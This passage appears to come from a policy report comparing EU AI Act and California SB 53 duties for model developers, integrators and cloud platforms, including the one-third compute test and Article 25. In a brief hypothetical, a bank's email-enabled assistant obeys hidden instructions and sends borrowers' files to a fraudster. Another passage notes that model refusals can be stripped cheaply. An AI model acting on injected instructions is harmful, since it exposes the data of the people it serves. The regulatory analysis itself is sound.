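| Applies from | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
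| Event that triggers a report | First supply on the EU market | Making the model available to a third party | Making the model available to a third party |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Preview mainly for evaluation | Unsettled | Exempt | Exempt |
| Preview for customers' own work | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

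A bank benefits from California's approach even if it has no contract with the developer, because it can read the public report. The report to the AI Office may be more detailed, but neither the bank nor its integrator has a right to see it. None of these deadlines gives the authorities a review period before launch, so a developer can publish its California report and deploy the model on the same day.

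### The one-third test

An integrator that retrains a model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the test. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original training took 3×10^25 operations, the line is

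(1/3) × 3×10^25 = 10^25 operations.

An integrator that spent 10^24 operations on retraining would have used about 3% of the original model's training compute, well below the one-third threshold. Under this test, Cursor would have become the provider of Composer 2 only if its own training used more than a third of the compute Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5.

Many developers keep their training figures secret. Freshfields explains that if the integrator neither knows the original amount nor can estimate it, the line for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25:

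(1/3) × 10^25 ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations.

In this example, an integrator that used 5×10^24 operations would become a provider only if the developer kept the original figure secret, because the threshold would be lower if the integrator didn't know that figure.

The integrator's duties are narrower than the original developer's. The integrator has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the integrator also takes on all the safety duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

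The test spares most integrators a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. If an integrator removed a model's refusals with 10^21 operations of retraining, the amount of computing would be one ten-thousandth of the threshold, even if the modified model gave instructions for attacks that the original refused to give.

An integrator can also make a model more capable without training it, for instance by running it many times on the same problem and choosing the best answer. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe this as one of four ways to get around limits on training. He suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough computing power on each answer. The Act's training thresholds do not count this extra computation.

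California's computing threshold for integrators is much higher than the EU's. The state's law, SB 53, counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A company that used 1.1×10^25 operations to retrain the model in the example would be a provider in the EU but would have no duties under SB 53.

### Changing what a system is for

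An integrator can acquire much heavier duties without retraining a model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and assess whether it complies with the law before selling it. The EU has delayed these rules until late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system.

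The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out how these duties move along the chain. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clerk's bank bought an assistant to summarize loan files and then set it up to score applicants, the bank could become a provider.

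Schnurr works through similar cases in recruitment. A company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking CVs clearly becomes a provider. It is less clear whether a company becomes one if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates. A strict reading could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers because a few employees used the assistant this way, but a lenient one would let a company avoid the rules by leaving staff to rank candidates with their own prompts.

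Replacing the model inside a high-risk system may also count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. This depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change in its first assessment. An integrator that expects to change models twice a year therefore has good reason to describe in advance both the changes and the tests each new model must pass.

An update to one system can also change how another behaves. In Schnurr's hospital example, one company's software estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another's uses that score to decide when to alert the ward. A planned update makes the first program more accurate but changes the distribution of its scores. The second program then raises alarms at the wrong times, although nobody has updated it. Each change on its own may fall short of a substantial modification, so the law might not require anyone to reassess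 the combination. Neumann and Singh worried about this kind of cascade. An integrator that feeds one model's answers into another could have the same problem.

When a new company becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider but must help the new one. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This is more than Article 53 explicitly guarantees an ordinary integrator.

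The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms might be enough, though Schnurr wants guidance on whether technical safeguards must support it. The new provider may still have a claim under another part of Article 25, which requires companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. That part has no such exception, but it is unclear which rule prevails.

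Schnurr finds that a company that changes a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. A developer with thousands of API customers may therefore not know that it owes one of them help until that customer asks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission spent the first year working with developers, especially those that had signed the Code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so that extension does not cover it.

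The Commission's FAQ explains these powers but describes no case in which the Commission has used them. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation, so a lack of announced fines would not prove that it was inactive. It could have persuaded a developer to repeat a test or delay a launch without telling the public. The system is therefore hard for outsiders to judge, as is the secret American review framework.

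The EU's Court of Justice could also change the one-third test. The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that relies on the test is less likely to be surprised by the Commission, but the Court may still interpret the Act differently.

### Duties for cloud platforms

Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts someone else's model has few duties concerning that model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed a larger role for companies that supply computing power. Ansari summarizes the role as four functions: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. A platform would protect models from theft, keep records that regulators can use, check what its customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

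Cloud platforms already do some of this by agreement, as AWS did when it stored Fable 5 prompts and withdrew the model at Anthropic's request. A legal duty would matter most where the platform's interests differ from the developer's. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models to companies in China that OpenAI does not serve. A law could require Microsoft to verify those customers to a common standard, whatever its contract with OpenAI allows.

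Egan and Heim had earlier proposed "know your customer" checks, like those banks run, for companies that rent computing power to train advanced AI. California's legislature passed a version in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. These checks work better for training than for everyday use. A company training a large model rents thousands of chips for months, so the platform has time to investigate the company. The clerk's assistant sends thousands of short requests a day, and a check on the platform's customer would identify the software company but not the clerk.

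Privacy is a serious objection to record-keeping. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues' warning that privacy already makes computing power hard to oversee, and he thinks the difficulty is greater when platforms monitor individual requests. A record that a company used 10,000 chips in March reveals little about anyone, but a stored prompt may contain a borrower's medical history. A legal duty to retain prompts would solve Anthropic's worry that competitors could win customers by offering zero retention, but only by taking that option away from everyone. A law could instead require platforms to keep identities and usage volumes for a long time, and prompt text only when software flags it.

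Compliance costs are a smaller problem for the largest platforms. A compliance team costing €5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a platform earning €10 billion and 10% at one earning €50 million. Uniform duties could drive small platforms out of the market and leave developers and integrators with fewer hosts. Regulators could avoid much of this by applying the heaviest duties only to platforms that host the most capable models.

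Open-weight models limit what these duties can achieve, because someone who runs a model on their own machines doesn't need a platform. Ansari cites Alexander, who considers control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete for this reason, and Gomes, who argues that restricting open-weight models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. This is a strong objection to relying on platforms alone, but it is weaker for the largest models, which few attackers can afford to run, and it does not apply to Claude or GPT while their weights remain secret.

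### Duties for integrators

Williams and colleagues considered whether governments should directly regulate downstream developers, the companies that fine-tune or modify other companies' models. According to Ansari's summary, they recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer. This order makes sense for dangers that come from the model itself, because the developer can test once for the ability to write exploits and every integrator benefits.

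It works less well for harm that arises inside the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise as Neumann and Singh, that no company sees the whole chain. Reed and colleagues had funding from Microsoft, which holds several positions in the chain and could benefit if others shared its responsibilities.

One proposal would keep a bank primarily responsible for its AI assistant and give its suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. If an assistant with access to email sent borrowers' files to a fraudster, the bank would answer to its regulator for allowing it. The integrator would share the blame if it had built the email tool without an approval step, and so would the developer if it had concealed how often the model obeyed hidden instructions. The principle is fair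 but hard to apply quickly, because someone has to investigate all three companies before deciding what each owes. Simple fixed duties, such as logging every action the assistant takes, would make the investigation easier.

### An economic model of regulation

Regulation can also affect the price and quality of products built on a model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied this with game theory, which analyses how parties respond to one another's choices. In their analysis, one developer sells fine-tuning and use of its model to two competing firms, which sell products to consumers. Each firm pays to prepare its data, while the developer pays for the computing and charges the firms fees. They assume that more fine-tuning improves the product.

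The study measured the effect on consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. Lower prices normally increase it, but a firm that earns less from each sale has less reason to invest in fine-tuning. Suppose an assistant is worth €100 a month to a bank and costs €70, for a surplus of €30. If a policy forces the price down to €60 and the firm's cuts to fine-tuning reduce the value to €85, the surplus falls to €25.

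In the model, policies that encourage price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while computing subsidies help only when those costs are low. As computing gets cheaper, a government might therefore have to switch from encouraging price competition to subsidizing computing. Policies that encourage competition on quality always help consumers, but they reduce the firms' profits and increase the developer's.

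This last result is relevant to disclosure rules. If integrators had to publish comparable error rates for their assistants, banks could more easily choose the better one, and integrators would have to spend more on quality. Integrators might oppose such a rule even if it cost little to follow, but developers would have a commercial reason to support it.

The model should not be the only basis for safety law. It includes only one developer, whereas a real integrator can often switch between Claude, GPT and an open-weight model. Many integrators also improve their products through instructions and document search, without fine-tuning. Consumer surplus covers only what buyers gain, so the model leaves out harm to others, such as a borrower whose file an assistant leaked.

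### Who can repair the harm

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm in an AI supply chain. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it happens. They apply these responses to a health-care example in three kinds of market and argue that a party's position and power affect whether it can obtain any of them. The markets are deliberately simplified, so the study is more useful for identifying who depends on whom than for predicting how often victims get help.

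Suppose an update causes the clerk's assistant to understate applicants' incomes, and the bank wrongly rejects 40 loans. The bank can immediately stop using the assistant and reopen the 40 decisions, but it cannot correct the cause. If the fault is in document search, only the integrator can fix it. If the new model misreads tables, the developer may have to retrain it. Hopkins and colleagues note that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare parts that let other industries isolate a failure and replace the faulty component.

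A company that trains the model, hosts it and sells the assistant could investigate every layer itself. The bank would have one supplier to hold responsible, but switching might be expensive. With three separate suppliers, the bank could replace one more easily, but each could blame the other two. A large bank could press all three for answers, whereas a rejected applicant probably doesn't know their names.

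The applicant depends on the bank to notice the error and on the suppliers to help trace it. Article 25's new duty to disclose failure modes could help if the assistant counts as a high-risk system and its provider has taken over that role from another company. For an ordinary summarizing tool, the bank would need similar terms in its contract. These would include a requirement to record which model version produced each summary, because the bank might not otherwise know which 40 applications to reopen.
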